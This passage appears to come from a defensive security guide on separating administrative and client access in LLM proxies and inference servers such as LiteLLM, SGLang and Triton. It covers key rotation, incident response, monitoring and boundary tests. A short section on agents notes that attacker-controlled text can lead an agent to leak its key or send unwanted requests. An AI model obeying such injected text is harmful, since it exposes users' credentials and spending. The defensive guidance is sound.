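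The Cyber Resilience Act is likely to matter most for proxies and inference servers. It does not require a server to refuse to start without a key, and it lets manufacturers base their measures on an assessment of the product's risks. A manufacturer could plausibly defend a server that has no key but listens only on the loopback address, though it would be much harder to defend one that accepts commands from every network.

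The manufacturers' duties apply to open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially. A company that sells a paid edition of a proxy would probably have to comply for that edition, while a volunteer who publishes an inference server for free would not. Organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use, such as foundations, have lighter duties. The Act's product requirements do not apply to a company that only installs a server for its own use, so an operator who turns authentication off does not break them.

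## Designing separate administrative and client access

Administrative and client access are fully separate when someone who steals an application's key, or takes over the application itself, can send model requests and do nothing else. Operators can check a platform against this standard with four tests:

1. Refusal test: the server refuses client keys on every management and debug route.
2. Model test: no model request needs an administrative key.
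3. Network test: nobody can connect to the management interface from a network where applications run.
4. Secrets test: no route that a client can read returns an administrative secret.

A platform needs to pass all four, because failing one can undo the others. SGLang protected weight replacement with an administrative key, but another route returned that key to callers who had none. LiteLLM's faulty role checks let callers with ordinary keys use management routes, which a network block would have prevented until the operator upgraded.

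Operators who follow Unique's *LiteLLM*, a guide to connecting a commercial chat product to a LiteLLM proxy, give the product's backend the proxy's master key. If the backend only sends prompts, a client key would work just as well, and an attacker who compromised the backend would not gain administrative access to the proxy.

The refusal test is harder to pass at companies that let developers create their own LiteLLM keys, because creating a key is a management operation. Developers should sign in to the dashboard to create a key, and the new key should allow only model requests so that it passes the test. For applications, LiteLLM offers service-account keys, which belong to a team and have no individual owner. These keys inherit no user's role, and they keep working when the employee who set up the application leaves.

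### Mechanisms of separation

#### Separate listeners and processes

An ordinary firewall filters traffic by address and port, so it cannot distinguish a chat request from a request to create a key when both arrive on the same port. If the management interface has its own listener (an address and port where a program accepts connections), one firewall rule can block applications from reaching it.

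Running management in a separate process is safer still, provided the client-facing process does not load the management routes. Strangers who used a misleading host header to get past LiteLLM's key check would then have had no management functions to call. If the client-facing process loads the routes but refuses requests for them, the separation still depends on a check inside the program.

LiteLLM's experimental split version runs administrative and client functions in separate processes, but its built-in entry point puts both behind one host name. According to LiteLLM's *Experimental Microservices Helm*, operators need an entry point to serve the dashboard over the network, so a team that only wants the dashboard may turn on the built-in one and expose the management routes to its applications. It is safer to leave the built-in entry point off and create two, one for client requests and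 one on an internal network for management and the dashboard.

LiteLLM's *High Availability Control Plane* describes another arrangement, in which one dashboard manages several self-contained proxies, each with its own users. An intruder who takes over one proxy does not automatically control the others. But the proxies presumably keep their management routes so that the dashboard can manage them, and operators still have to block applications from reaching those routes.

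The UK Ministry of Justice's *AI Gateway* runs two copies of LiteLLM with a shared database, one for model requests and one for administration. Both are behind one internet-facing load balancer, but administrative traffic has its own host name, and a web firewall accepts it only from a separate list of permitted addresses. Administrators sign in through Microsoft Entra ID, the department's identity service.

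This design passes the network test as long as no application's address is on the administrative list. However, applications inside the same cluster may be able to bypass the load balancer and connect directly to the administrative copy. A network rule inside the cluster would block those connections.

#### Lists of permitted routes

A list of permitted routes is safer than a list of forbidden ones because a new release may add management routes that the operator doesn't know to forbid. LiteLLM's paid edition can enforce a list of permitted routes itself. LiteLLM's *Control Public & Private Routes* explains that the proxy exposes every route by default, but once the operator sets the list, it refuses requests to any unlisted route that requires a key. Health checks that need no key stay reachable.

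The list of allowed routes applies to every caller, including administrators. If clients and administrators share a proxy, omitting the management routes from the list blocks administrators too, while including them leaves those routes open to attack. The list therefore works best on a separate LiteLLM instance that handles only client traffic.

A separate LiteLLM setting restricts chosen routes to administrators. It accepts only exact names, so a pattern meant to cover all the key-management routes protects none of them. The setting that makes routes public does accept patterns, and a wildcard there can expose a whole group of routes by mistake.

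Operators without a licence can put the list of allowed routes in a reverse proxy. A typical application needs only the routes for chat, embeddings and listing models. The reverse proxy helps only if a firewall blocks direct connections to LiteLLM's own port.

#### Role checks and limits on what a key can grant

Each management function should check the caller's role, as Obsidian Security recommends. When a caller creates or edits a key, the server should also compare every requested permission, including routes, models, budget and lifetime, with the caller's own and refuse any that exceed them.

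Budgets also need a check on the total across keys. If a user with a $50 budget can create ten keys with $50 each, every key is within the user's limit, but together they allow $500 of spending. A user or team budget prevents this if the server counts spending from all the keys against it.

LiteLLM's limits on team administrators can be quite detailed. A proxy administrator can let them lower their team's budget and, through a separate setting, raise it up to their organisation's budget. Only a proxy administrator can remove the team's budget. According to LiteLLM, raises have no ceiling if the team belongs to no organisation or to one without a budget, so a proxy administrator should set the organisation's budget before allowing them.

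Team membership needs the same rule. LiteLLM lets users join some teams without an invitation. Before *v1.84.0*, someone outside such a team could use this feature to add a team administrator. The release notes for that version report that these users can now add only themselves, and only as ordinary members.

#### Personal accounts and single sign-on

Administrators should each have their own account, so that the audit log shows who made each change and the company can remove one person's access without affecting anyone else's. With single sign-on, they log in through the company's identity provider, which can require a second factor and lets the company revoke departing employees' access in one place. LiteLLM includes single sign-on and audit logs in its paid licence.

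LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1* describes a September 2026 release candidate in which password login stays on after operators enable single sign-on, unless they explicitly choose sign-on-only login. While password login is on, an attacker can still guess or steal a password, although the release requires new passwords to have at least 12 characters and a mix of character types.

The release also makes LiteLLM assign the most powerful role when the identity provider sends several for one user. Someone who is an auditor in one group and a proxy administrator in a forgotten group therefore becomes an administrator at their next login. Operators should review those groups before upgrading.

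#### First-use keys

A new installation has no accounts, so creating the first one requires an initial credential. Ideally the server generates this credential at random, accepts it until the first administrator has an account, and then rejects it.

In the example in LiteLLM's *Internal User Self-Serve*, an invitation link lasts seven days. As of version 1.84.0, opening the link gives the new user a token that lasts 15 minutes and works only for that invitation. The user exchanges the token for a working key when they set a password, and nobody can accept the same invitation twice. In earlier versions, opening the link was enough to get a working key.

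Operators cannot remove LiteLLM's master key entirely, because the proxy stops checking keys without one. Once personal accounts work, they can take the master key out of every script, replace it with a new random value and keep that value in a secret store for emergencies. Before replacing the key, they should make sure the proxy has a separate salt key, because otherwise the master key also encrypts the stored provider keys.

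### How current designs compare

The table applies the four tests to six designs, based on their makers' documentation. "LiteLLM, split" means running one copy of LiteLLM for clients and another for administrators, with paid settings that turn off the routes each copy doesn't need.

| Design | Refusal test | Model test | Network test | Secrets test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, one container | Depends on the role of the key's owner | Passes, with a database | Fails; one port | Improved in 2026, but operators should check |
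| LiteLLM, split | Passes on the client copy | Passes | Passes if the network keeps clients from the administrative copy | As above |
| SGLang with both keys set | Passes on routes marked for administrators | Passes | Fails; one port | Failed in July 2026; fix unclear |
| Triton with restricted groups | Passes for the groups the operator lists | Passes | Fails; same ports | No documented failure |
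| OpenAI | Passes | Passes | Fails; same public host | Passes |
| Anthropic | Passes for workspace keys, but not for administrators' personal keys | Passes | Fails; public service | Passes |

Only the split version of LiteLLM can pass the network test without a route-based filter in front of it. Operators of the others have to add that filter themselves.

#### LiteLLM's returned secrets

LiteLLM has removed secrets from several responses. Version 1.84.0 stopped returning credentials stored with document collections and stopped copying request parameters, which could include credentials, into some error messages. In version 1.101.0rc1, the route that lists agents hides stored credentials even from administrators, who can replace a credential but not read it.

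Version 1.84.0 also changed how LiteLLM labels requests made with the master key. Earlier versions passed a hash of the key to the spending logs and metrics, and the master-key check accepted either the hash or the key. It is unclear whether an outside caller could have logged in with the hash, but anyone who could read the metrics may have had something close to an administrative credential. LiteLLM now uses a fixed label in the logs and accepts only the key.

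According to haimaker's *Config settings*, a copy of LiteLLM's list of settings, operators can stop the proxy from returning the master key to the dashboard through its user-information route. The setting's existence suggests that some versions returned the key by default. Operators should turn it on if their version has it, and check what the route returns to an ordinary user.

#### SGLang's two keys

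The operator sets both of SGLang's keys when starting the server, and all administrators share the administrative key. SGLang has only one address setting and one port setting, so operators need a reverse proxy with a list of permitted routes to keep applications away from the control routes.

#### Triton's restricted groups

Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, sorts its routes into nine groups, including inference, model loading, statistics and logging. NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* describes a beta feature that lets operators require a secret value in a request header for any group. Operators can set one secret for inference and another for model loading, which serve as a client key and an administrative key.

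Groups that the operator does not list stay open. NVIDIA's example reserves five groups for administrators but leaves out logging, so an operator who copies it leaves logging unprotected. Triton also accepts requests over both HTTP and gRPC by default and restricts each separately, so an operator who restricts only HTTP leaves the same functions open over gRPC.

Triton is stricter by default: it loads its models at startup and then refuses changes, because a caller who can add a model may be able to run code on the server. Leaving a dangerous function off is safer than guarding it with a key, and most servers that only answer requests don't need to change models while running. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* assumes that a gateway in front of Triton will handle authorisation and that only trusted requests will reach the server.

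#### Administrative keys at model providers

According to OpenAI's *Admin APIs*, callers need an administrative key to manage an organisation and cannot use that key for anything else. Mistral's *Admin API overview* likewise states that a user's standard key never gives administrative access.

If a proxy rejects administrative keys for model requests, an application given one by mistake will fail on its first prompt, and the team will notice. A LiteLLM master key works for prompts, so an application that holds one can run for years without anyone noticing.

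Only an organisation's owners can create its administrative keys, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. OpenAI's *Admin API Keys* shows that the full key appears only when someone creates it, and later listings return a shortened value. An intruder who can list the keys therefore cannot copy the full keys from the list.

OpenAI uses the same host name, api.openai.com, for its management routes and its models, so a company firewall that allows prompts to that host also allows management requests. ChatGPT workspaces have separate administrative keys and a separate management host, according to OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console*, so a firewall can block applications from reaching that host.

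Anthropic separates administrative and client access less strictly. Anthropic's *Admin API* lists three kinds of credential that the management interface accepts: an administrative key, a short-lived login token, and a personal or service-account key that is not tied to one workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account). A personal key has all its owner's permissions, so an administrator's everyday key can also manage the organisation.

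If an administrator sets up a company's LLM proxy with their own unrestricted Anthropic key, an intruder who steals it from the proxy can change the company's members and settings at Anthropic. A key tied to one workspace doesn't give the intruder that access.

Administrative keys for Anthropic's developer platform all have the same broad access, according to Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key*. Customers of its enterprise product can choose narrower permissions, such as reading usage reports, but cannot change those permissions after creating the key. Enterprise keys lack the "admin" prefix that developer-platform keys have, so a secret scanner that looks only for that prefix will miss them.

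Anthropic also limits what a thief can do with an administrative key. Its management interface cannot create model keys, so people have to create them in the web console. The thief could still invite an accomplice as a developer to create one there, but the invitation would leave a record that the company might notice.

### Protecting the secrets behind the interfaces

Microsoft recommends that organisations treat AI gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", the category for systems whose compromise would give an intruder control of much else. The advice it issued after investigating intrusions covers client keys, provider keys, the database and network traffic.

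#### Provider keys in a secret store

Microsoft advises giving each team its own client key with a spending limit, and keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of the proxy's environment variables. A secret store is a service that releases each secret only to programs with permission to read it and usually logs each access. It keeps provider keys out of configuration files and lets the company replace them in one place.

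Keys kept in a secret store can still be exposed once they reach the proxy. The Ministry of Justice keeps secrets in AWS Secrets Manager and uses a separate program to copy them into Kubernetes. If Kubernetes then passes them to LiteLLM as environment variables, an intruder who reads the environment will still find them, as the attackers did on the proxy that Microsoft investigated. The proxy can instead fetch keys directly from the store, but LiteLLM lists this among its paid features. Either way, the proxy needs the provider key in memory to call the provider.

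#### Narrow database rights

When the client and administrative copies share a database, an intruder in the client copy may be able to bypass the separation by editing database records. With full rights to the database, they could change an ordinary user's role to proxy administrator and, if they could reach the administrative copy, sign in to it as that user.

Microsoft recommends limiting the proxy's PostgreSQL account to the objects it needs. The client copy has to read keys, budgets and model settings and record spending, but has no obvious need to edit users' roles or change the database structure. PostgreSQL can grant rights on individual tables and columns. Operators would need to test a restricted account, because a missing permission could stop LiteLLM from recording costs or enforcing budgets.

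Upgrades complicate this because a new LiteLLM version may need to change the database's structure. In the Ministry of Justice's design, the copy that serves applications makes these changes, so the most exposed process needs some of the broadest database rights. LiteLLM's split version instead uses a separate job that runs only during installation and upgrades. An operator could give that job its own database account, although LiteLLM's example defines only one account for all database writes.

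The split version can also log in to Amazon's database service with short-lived tokens instead of a password. A token copied from the proxy soon expires, but an intruder still on the machine can request another. The Ministry of Justice decided against this feature for now because it saw limited benefits over its existing approach.

#### Limits on outgoing traffic

A client-facing proxy normally connects only to the model providers, its database and perhaps a logging service. Microsoft recommends blocking all other outbound connections by default, including those to bare IP addresses and unusual ports. A rule based on destination applies to every program an intruder might use to send data, which is useful because the attackers on the LiteLLM proxy tried several.

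Name lookups can carry stolen data too. The attackers encoded information in the host names that the proxy looked up, and the lookups reached the attackers' name server even if the proxy never connected to that server. Microsoft therefore recommends filtering and logging these lookups.

Restricting outgoing traffic will not stop every theft. An intruder can retrieve stolen data in the reply to the request used to break in, as attackers did on decoys. They could also upload data to their own account at a model provider that the firewall permits. The restrictions are still worthwhile because they block the downloads and remote control that the intruders in Microsoft's LiteLLM case relied on.

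### Agents as clients

An agent needs tighter limits than most applications because it acts on text from web pages, documents and other sources that an attacker may control. Such text could cause the agent to reveal its key or send requests the user never wanted. An agent should therefore hold only a client key that expires soon, has a small budget and gives access only to the few models the agent needs.

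Agents can also gain access to administrative keys by accident. Anthropic's programming library can read an administrative key from `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, the environment variable that applications commonly use for model keys. A coding agent started from the same command-line session can read the key too. Anthropic advises using a session reserved for administration when working with its login tokens, which also makes sense for administrative keys. OpenAI uses a separate variable, `OPENAI_ADMIN_KEY`, which makes a mix-up less likely but doesn't stop an agent from reading the key.

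An agent should not create its own key. A small launcher program can create a new key for each agent, start the agent with it and delete the key when the task ends. The launcher needs access to the management interface, but not the master key. LiteLLM's paid edition can let team members create keys for their own team only. If an intruder steals a launcher credential restricted this way, the team's budget limits the intruder's total spending.

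An agent that sends many requests at once can overrun a small budget before the proxy records the costs. LiteLLM has an optional stricter check that rejects a request if its highest likely cost exceeds the remaining budget. If the agent has not set a maximum answer length, the check assumes about 16,000 tokens.

LiteLLM's release notes list Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a 10,000-token prompt costs $0.10 and a 16,000-token answer costs $0.80. The proxy would refuse the request if the key had less than $0.90 left, even if the real answer would have cost a few cents, so an agent with a $1 budget might manage only one or two requests. Setting a maximum answer length makes small budgets more practical.

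### A worked deployment

Suppose a company runs LiteLLM in one container on port 4000. Its support chatbot, document-search tool and coding agents all use the master key, as do two platform engineers and a finance analyst who checks spending. The company also runs its own model on an SGLang server with an administrative key but no client key, and a training job replaces the weights every night.

The company can separate access in stages without interrupting its applications:

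1. The engineers create a team key for the chatbot and another for the search tool, each with its own budget and list of models, and set up a launcher for the agents. They move the applications over one at a time while the master key still works. From version 1.84.0, they can search the spending log for LiteLLM's master-key label to find any application they missed.
2. They turn on single sign-on, give themselves personal administrator accounts and give the analyst a read-only role. After checking that everyone can log in, they turn off password login.
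3. They start a second copy of LiteLLM on a separate management network and turn off its model routes. On the original copy, they turn off the dashboard and the management routes.
4. They confirm that LiteLLM has a separate salt key, then replace the master key, because the old one is probably still in the applications' configuration files and backups.
5. They give the two copies different database accounts, move the provider keys to a secret store and restrict outgoing traffic.
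6. They set a client key on SGLang and store it in LiteLLM as they would a provider key. A reverse proxy in front of SGLang accepts chat requests only from LiteLLM and control requests only from the training machine.

| Caller | Access before | Access after |
|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | Everything on LiteLLM | Two models, up to $300 a month |
| Document search | Everything on LiteLLM | One chat model and one embedding model, up to $200 a month |
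| Each coding agent | Everything on LiteLLM | One model for eight hours, up to $10 |
| Agent launcher | Did not exist | Creates and deletes keys for the agents' team, whose budget is $1,000 a month |
| Platform engineers | Everything on LiteLLM, through a shared key | Everything on LiteLLM, through personal accounts on the management network |
| Finance analyst | Everything on LiteLLM | Reads keys and spending but changes nothing |
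| Training job | SGLang's control routes, from any internal machine | SGLang's control routes, from the training machine only |
| Other internal machines | SGLang's models without a key; LiteLLM's management interface with a stolen or guessed key | LiteLLM's model routes, with a valid client key |

After the change, an intruder in the chatbot could spend about $300 a month on two models and read the chatbot's own conversations, but could no longer create keys or redirect other applications' prompts.

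The company needs LiteLLM's paid licence for single sign-on, the route switches and the launcher's team permissions. Without it, a reverse proxy can filter the routes, and the engineers can use personal accounts with strong passwords. The launcher would need a carefully guarded account that can create keys, and the company would have to rely on that account's own budget. A small team that cannot do everything at once should start with separate client keys, which need no licence and remove the master key from every application.

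### What an intruder in the client-facing process can still reach

Even with separate administrative and client access, an intruder who runs code in the process that handles client requests can take the provider keys, the database password and the salt key, and alter the answers sent to clients.

An intruder who compromises the client copy may also get the master key. In LiteLLM's example for its route switches, the client and administrative copies use the same master key. If they share a key, the firewall should block both the applications and the client copy from connecting to the administrative copy, so that the intruder can't use the key there. Different master keys would be better and should be possible if both copies share a salt key that is separate from the master keys, but operators should test this before relying on it.

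Turning off the client copy's management routes gives little protection against an intruder who can run programs and has the database password. The intruder could start another copy of LiteLLM with those routes turned on, or edit the database directly. Whether they can create an administrator then depends on the rights of the client copy's database account.

Sharing a host machine can also undermine the separation. Microsoft found that attackers who broke into Kestra, a program for automating workflows, used the Docker socket to read the environment variables of other containers on the same machine. Programs control Docker through this socket. If the client copy of LiteLLM had access to it, an intruder could get the administrative copy's secrets too. The client copy does not need the socket to serve models, so operators should not give it access.

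Microsoft also suggests preventing programs from running in temporary directories, where the attackers put their downloads. This would have blocked some of their later programs but not the Python code that first stole the credentials, because that code ran through the interpreter already on the machine.

Companies can reduce the loss further by running separate proxies for different applications. If the support chatbot and the coding agents use separate proxies, each with its own provider account, database and spending limit, an intruder who breaks into one proxy cannot read the prompts sent through the other or spend its budget. Each extra proxy is another server to update, so this makes most sense for applications that handle especially sensitive data or that outsiders can reach.

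## Rotating keys, watching for misuse and testing the boundary

A platform that passes the four tests when it goes live can fail them a month later, after an upgrade changes a default or someone creates an administrator key for a script. Operators also need a plan for responding to a leaked key. Some obvious fixes leave the intruder with access, and one can make every stored credential unreadable.

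### Taking inventory

TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports a warning from the security company Check Point that many platforms and internal tools for building AI applications contain LiteLLM. An organisation may therefore run copies that it never set up as a proxy, and it cannot patch them or replace their keys without knowing they exist.

Package lists from build systems and container images show which machines contain LiteLLM, vLLM or SGLang, but not whether LiteLLM runs as a proxy or only as a Python library. This matters because the host-header fault affected only the proxy, while the malicious October release ran on any machine that had the package. A scan of the organisation's own network shows which copies accept connections, and logs of outgoing traffic can reveal machines that call model providers but are not on any list.

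For each server, the inventory should hold what someone will need in a hurry:

- the owner, the exact version and the ports it listens on;
- where the administrative key is kept, and whether LiteLLM has a separate salt key;
- the provider accounts, database and cloud identity it uses;
- every person and program with an administrative role.

Administrator accounts used by programs are easy to forget. Phase, a secrets manager that can replace LiteLLM client keys automatically, has operators create a proxy administrator account for it, with a key limited to a few routes. After a break-in, someone has to be able to tell that legitimate account from an intruder's.

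### The order of work after a suspected exposure

1. Block the management interface at the firewall, and the whole proxy if an intruder may have run code on it. Leave the machine on.
2. Copy the logs to a system that the proxy's credentials cannot reach.
3. Revoke the administrative key.
4. Remove the client keys and accounts that someone may have created with it.
5. Revoke the provider keys and cloud credentials that the proxy could use, and change the database password.
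6. Check model addresses, callbacks, guardrails and tool servers for changes. Then enter the new provider keys.

Saving the logs comes before replacing the master key because replacement means restarting every copy of the proxy, which destroys anything an intruder kept only in memory. Intruders also delete records. In BerriAI's first account of the October attack, reported by Help Net Security, the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the release jobs, which left investigators with fewer logs.

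Operators should revoke the administrative key before removing the intruder's client keys, since the intruder could otherwise create more. The search for those client keys should go back to the earliest date the administrative key could have leaked, and include accounts with unremarkable names. After the October attack, BerriAI's staff found an unexpected account with an innocuous name on their own proxy, although the attacker had got in with the unrevoked master key.

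In a planned rotation, it is sensible to enter the new provider keys before revoking the old ones, because revoking first stops the applications until new keys are in place. MLflow, an open-source platform with its own model gateway, suggests adding the new key as a second connection, moving the applications over, watching for errors and only then deleting the old key. If the old key was stolen, this order lets the thief keep spending while the team watches for errors. If a callback or a changed address is still in place, the thief gets the new key too. Building a second proxy with new keys avoids most of the interruption caused by revoking first, provided nobody copies the old proxy's settings to it unchecked.

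Check Point recommends replacing provider keys if there is any sign that unauthorised users got into the gateway before it was patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*. That test is too lenient for a proxy with poor logs, which may not have recorded an intrusion. Jensen and Wang explain that, after October, BerriAI also revoked tokens it had not traced to the attacker.

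Stolen credentials also circulate for a long time. Help Net Security reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack on LiteLLM and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Five months after the theft, any credentials in the archive that their owners had not revoked could still have worked.

### Replacing LiteLLM's master key

A new master key locks out anyone who has only the old one. It also ends every dashboard session, because LiteLLM signs session tokens with the master key. Client keys keep working, including any that an intruder made, because their stored hashes do not depend on the master key. Administrator accounts, stolen provider keys and any login key on the machine also keep working.

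How to make the change depends on what encrypts the credentials in the database.

| Situation | Procedure |
|---|---|
| A separate salt key, which has not leaked | Set a new master key and restart every copy of the proxy |
| No salt key | Start the proxy with the new master key and give it the old one too, so that it can re-encrypt what it has stored |
| A salt key that has leaked | Set a new salt key and enter every stored credential again |

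The dangerous mistake in the first row is using LiteLLM's management request to replace the master key on a proxy that has a salt key. The request re-encrypts the stored credentials with the new master key, which such a proxy never uses to read them. LiteLLM warns that this can make the whole installation unusable.

Without a salt key, the operator must re-encrypt the stored values, either through that same request or at startup. The startup method covers more, including single sign-on settings and callback credentials. The operator puts the old master key in `LITELLM_MIGRATE_FROM_MASTER_KEY`, and the proxy converts the stored values before it serves any traffic. If the database fails halfway, the proxy normally refuses to start and continues from the same point next time. Operators should back up the database first, but anyone with the old master key can still decrypt and use the provider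 keys in that backup until the providers revoke them.

For proxies that have no salt key, LiteLLM also suggests setting one to the current master key's value, after which the master key can be changed freely. This shortcut is convenient for routine maintenance but a poor idea after a leak, because the leaked string would still protect every stored credential. It is better then to migrate to a new master key, set the salt key to that new value, and change the master key again.

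The work in the third row overlaps with replacing the provider keys. If the team sets the new salt key before entering the new provider keys, it only has to enter them once.

A smaller problem is that a master key written directly in LiteLLM's configuration file takes precedence over the environment variable. If someone changes only the variable, the old key will still work after the proxy restarts, and they may not notice unless they test it.

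#### Proxies that refuse to start

According to LiteLLM's current guide, the proxy now exits at startup if the master key is missing, blank or a publicly known value such as the one in the old tutorials. This closes the gap Wiz measured in February. If the database holds credentials encrypted with the unsafe key, the error message includes the steps for migrating them.

Those steps fix the configuration, but strangers may have been using the proxy for months before an upgrade revealed the problem. If an operator follows only the error message, the proxy gets a strong master key, but any client keys the strangers created still work. A proxy that was reachable with an unsafe key needs the full sequence of work described above.

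### Signs worth an alert

| Sign | Where to look | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A management request from a network where applications run | Logs of the reverse proxy or load balancer | An intruder on the management network, or one who edits the database directly |
| A new administrator or a changed role | LiteLLM's audit log, or a daily comparison of the user list | Use of the master key or an existing administrator's account |
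| A changed model address | The audit log, or a daily comparison of settings | Callbacks that alter answers, and changes reversed before the next comparison |
| The proxy process starting a shell | Security software on the machine | Code that stays inside the proxy process |
| Unexplained spending at a provider | The provider's usage reports | Theft of prompts, stolen keys not yet used, and use too small to stand out |

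On a well-separated platform, the most useful sign of misuse is a management request from an application's network, because there should be none. If the firewall works, it blocks the request, and the alert warns the team early that an application may have been taken over. On a platform where developers create their own keys from the same network, legitimate requests will trigger the alert all day.

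Spotting the second and third signs requires records that many installations do not keep. LiteLLM's v1.99.0 release turned audit logging on by default, but only for proxies with an enterprise licence. A reasonable substitute is a scheduled script that saves the list of users, roles and model addresses and reports any changes, though it cannot show who made them.

Comparing model addresses would also have missed CVE-2026-59823, a flaw fixed in LiteLLM 1.83.9. According to TechRadar, it let an ordinary user send LiteLLM's requests, with the provider key attached, to a third-party server. The redirection seems to have come from the user's own request, so the stored address would not have had to change. A log of outgoing connections would have shown the unfamiliar destination.

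In its LiteLLM case, Microsoft's earliest high-value clue is the gateway starting a shell, downloader or Python interpreter, since routing prompts normally requires none of them. Microsoft's published searches also cover commands that read the process's environment or mention LiteLLM's database tables, and it gives more weight to matches that come with outgoing connections. Proxies that run local tool servers start programs legitimately, so their operators have to list the expected ones.

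The RAGFlow intrusion shows the limits of watching for new processes, because code that copies provider keys from inside the application doesn't need to start a shell each time someone enters a key. Microsoft saw that the server had fetched an address the attacker had supplied, without starting any program, several days before the attacker ran code. An alert on unfamiliar outgoing connections might have given the operator those days to react.

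Spending is the slowest sign of misuse and the hardest to interpret. In July 2026, a LiteLLM fault stopped prompt caching from working properly for Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock, and LiteLLM reports that teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold for the same usage, with no theft involved. Comparing the provider's bill with the proxy's own total helps. If the provider charges $4,600 and the proxy recorded $4,100, someone may be using the provider key outside the proxy, although a missing entry in LiteLLM's price list could also explain the $500 difference.

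Key guessing deserves its own alert, triggered by repeated refusals on management routes. LiteLLM blocks an IP address for five minutes after more than ten wrong dashboard passwords in a minute, if the operator has specified which reverse proxies to trust. According to LiteLLM, this limit does not cover master keys sent directly to the API, so an attacker can keep guessing there.

### The boundary test

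Check Point advises operators to confirm that users with limited roles are limited in practice, because the software may not enforce all the limits in the settings. The table gives a small test, with one route of each kind and the responses to expect when the test is run from a network that can reach all the routes. Codes 401 and 403 are refusals, 200 means success, and 404 means the route does not exist.

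| Route | No key | Invalid key | Client key | Administrative key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client: list the available models | 401 | 401 | 200 | 200 on LiteLLM; refused where the software separates the two |
| Management: list all users | 401 | 401 | 403 | 200 |
| Debug: read the detailed configuration | No connection or 404 | No connection or 404 | No connection or 404 | No connection or 404 |

All three routes are read-only, so an unexpected success does no damage. The client key must belong to an ordinary user or to no one, because an administrator's key would rightly succeed in the second row. The test fails if any request returns 200 where the table lists a refusal. The exact refusal code matters less, and it varies by product. LiteLLM, for example, has returned 401 rather than 403 for a valid key that lacked permission for a model.

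Each column catches something the others can miss. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, describes a missing role check on LiteLLM's settings route. Only the client-key column would have caught it. A test that sent no key might have missed the MCP session flaw in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), because that attack used a made-up token. Operators who use MCP tools should add the MCP session route to the table.

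The test should also run from an application's network, where every management request should fail to connect. It should run directly against the proxy's own port as well, because a web firewall or reverse proxy in front of it may block attacks on the host-header fault (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388*). A test through that outer layer can therefore pass while the proxy behind it is still open to anyone who can reach it by another route.

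The test reveals missing checks and configuration mistakes, and a script can finish all twelve requests in seconds. It cannot replace upgrades, because ordinary requests like these will not trigger a flaw that needs a specially written header or key.

#### After every upgrade

Upgrades can change who has access even when the operator changes nothing else. LiteLLM 1.101.0rc1 gives users the strongest role their identity provider sends. It also changed how LiteLLM handles SCIM, a standard that identity providers use to add and remove users automatically. Before that release, a request with an empty list of groups removed a user from every team, and now it removes them from none. A company that relied on such requests would have kept sending them without noticing that people still had access. Routine tests should therefore include an account that the company has just removed from a team.

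Later versions of vLLM have required a key for more paths, so rolling back to an older release can open routes that were closed during the test.

#### While the database is unavailable

LiteLLM has an option to let callers in when the database fails, and a test on a healthy system cannot show whether it is on. Operators should repeat the test on a trial copy with its database connection cut, using a client key not previously used on that proxy. No response should grant more access than the table lists.

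LiteLLM v1.84.8 refuses the request with a 5xx server error when a database fault interrupts the key check, which is correct because the proxy has not established who is calling. Some versions from before the end of April 2026 might not answer at all. LiteLLM found that the proxy could freeze for 30 to 120 seconds while trying to reconnect, long enough for Kubernetes to kill it. This is an outage rather than a security hole, but it gives operators a reason to turn on the permissive setting.

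### How soon to install a fix

LiteLLM operators have many security fixes to install. LiteLLM's *June Townhall Updates* reports 24 vulnerabilities patched in four weeks, and the July update reports 38 security fixes. The company moved to weekly minor versions in April and announced in June that it would focus support on the four most recent stable lines. At that pace, a version drops out of support about a month after its release. In November the company said it would change its release pace and try a long-term support version, which should suit organisations that cannot upgrade every few weeks.

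Waiting for a full technical account of a flaw is a mistake. Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* reports that Check Point published its analysis on 13 October 2026, but the second of the two fixes it covered had been available since 17 April. Attackers had been probing the settings route since the spring.

Installing every release within minutes is also risky. The malicious packages of March were available for about 40 minutes, and the October release for less than three hours. Waiting until each release is a day old before putting it into production would have avoided them all. A day is also shorter than the 36 hours that passed before the first attack Sysdig recorded on the key-lookup flaw, though attackers may exploit the next flaw sooner. For a severe flaw on a reachable proxy, operators can block the affected routes at once and upgrade the next day.

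### LiteLLM's private registry

BerriAI argues in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) that anyone can now ask an AI model to compare two releases and identify the flaw that the newer one fixes. Publishing a fix therefore discloses the flaw, so the company expects attacks to follow releases rather than advisories. The private registry delays that disclosure until some users have had time to upgrade.

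Between 6 and 27 October 2026, BerriAI gave customers credentials for a private package registry to fix a flaw in its proxy, while the public releases continued without the fix. The flaw let a stranger who could reach the proxy become an administrator and, in some configurations, run code on the machine. It affected only installations with an enterprise licence, so BerriAI could try to notify the people at risk. The first public versions to include the fix were 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5.

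Jensen and colleagues call the trial successful because customers had time to upgrade before attackers had the information they needed, but they do not report how many upgraded. Reaching every customer and making sure each had applied the fix was so difficult that the secrecy lasted a week longer than planned. Release engineers spent most of those three weeks building and testing everything twice, which the company considers unsustainable.

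Open-source users can object that they would keep running software its makers know to be dangerous while paying customers are protected. The trial avoided this conflict because the flaw did not affect unlicensed installations. The next severe flaw may affect everyone. Every organisation in the scheme would then hold a copy of the fix, which an employee or intruder could compare with the public version.

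Events during the trial strengthen the objection. From 10 October, the attacker who later published the malicious release had owner access to all of BerriAI's GitHub repositories. If the private fix was in one of them, at least one hostile outsider could have read it more than two weeks before the public could. After the malicious release, Wiz's researchers named 1.106.2 as the most recent safe version. It contained no malicious code, but it predated 1.106.5, so a licensed installation that followed the advice still had the secret flaw, which Wiz could not have known about.

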